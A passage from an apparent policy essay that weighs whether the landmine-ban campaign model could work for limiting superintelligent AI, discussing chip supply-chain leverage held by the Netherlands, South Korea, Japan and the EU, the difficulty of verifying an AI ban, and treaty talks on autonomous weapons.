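A partial ban would also protect people less from superintelligence than from mines. When half the world's countries stop laying mines, their farmers are safer whatever the other half do. But one uncontrolled superintelligence built in California or Shanghai could harm everyone, if the technology is as dangerous as campaigners fear, almost regardless of how many other countries had renounced it. People who accept this argument have good reason to focus on Washington and Beijing, as Guerreschi's coalition now does.

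A serious counterargument is that middle-sized states have leverage over AI that they never had over mines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. The European Union can also decide which models companies may sell to its 450 million people. If these governments acted together, they could deny equipment or access to customers to any developer that refused outside testing.

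They may not dare to do so. The Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, but the United States encouraged them to. To put pressure on American developers, they would have to threaten supplies to the factories in Taiwan that make American chips, while relying on the United States for their defence. The five countries that left the landmine treaty put their security first on a much smaller issue. Rules for the European market are more realistic, although a company could obey them and still train a more dangerous model for its own use at home.

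The method also depends on a ban that people can easily understand and check. An expert can examine a mine and tell whether a footstep would set it off, but nobody can yet examine a model and establish that it is superintelligent or about to become so. The groups now asking for AI limits are as varied as the landmine coalition, but the disaster they most want to prevent hasn't happened, so it has no survivors who can testify. People harmed by existing AI can, though their testimony would support narrower rules. The method is better suited to weapons that choose their own targets, because many countries could make them and their victims would be visible. Human Rights Watch and other veterans of the landmine campaign have sought a treaty on such weapons since 2013, and governments have spent years discussing it in the same consensus-based Geneva forum.

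Willing states could also negotiate an AI treaty in the hope that Washington and Beijing would join later. The early members could agree on definitions and practise inspections on their own data centres, so that officials would have a tested text ready if an accident changed the two presidents' minds. But the United States, China and Russia still haven't joined the landmine ban after 29 years, and Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within a year.
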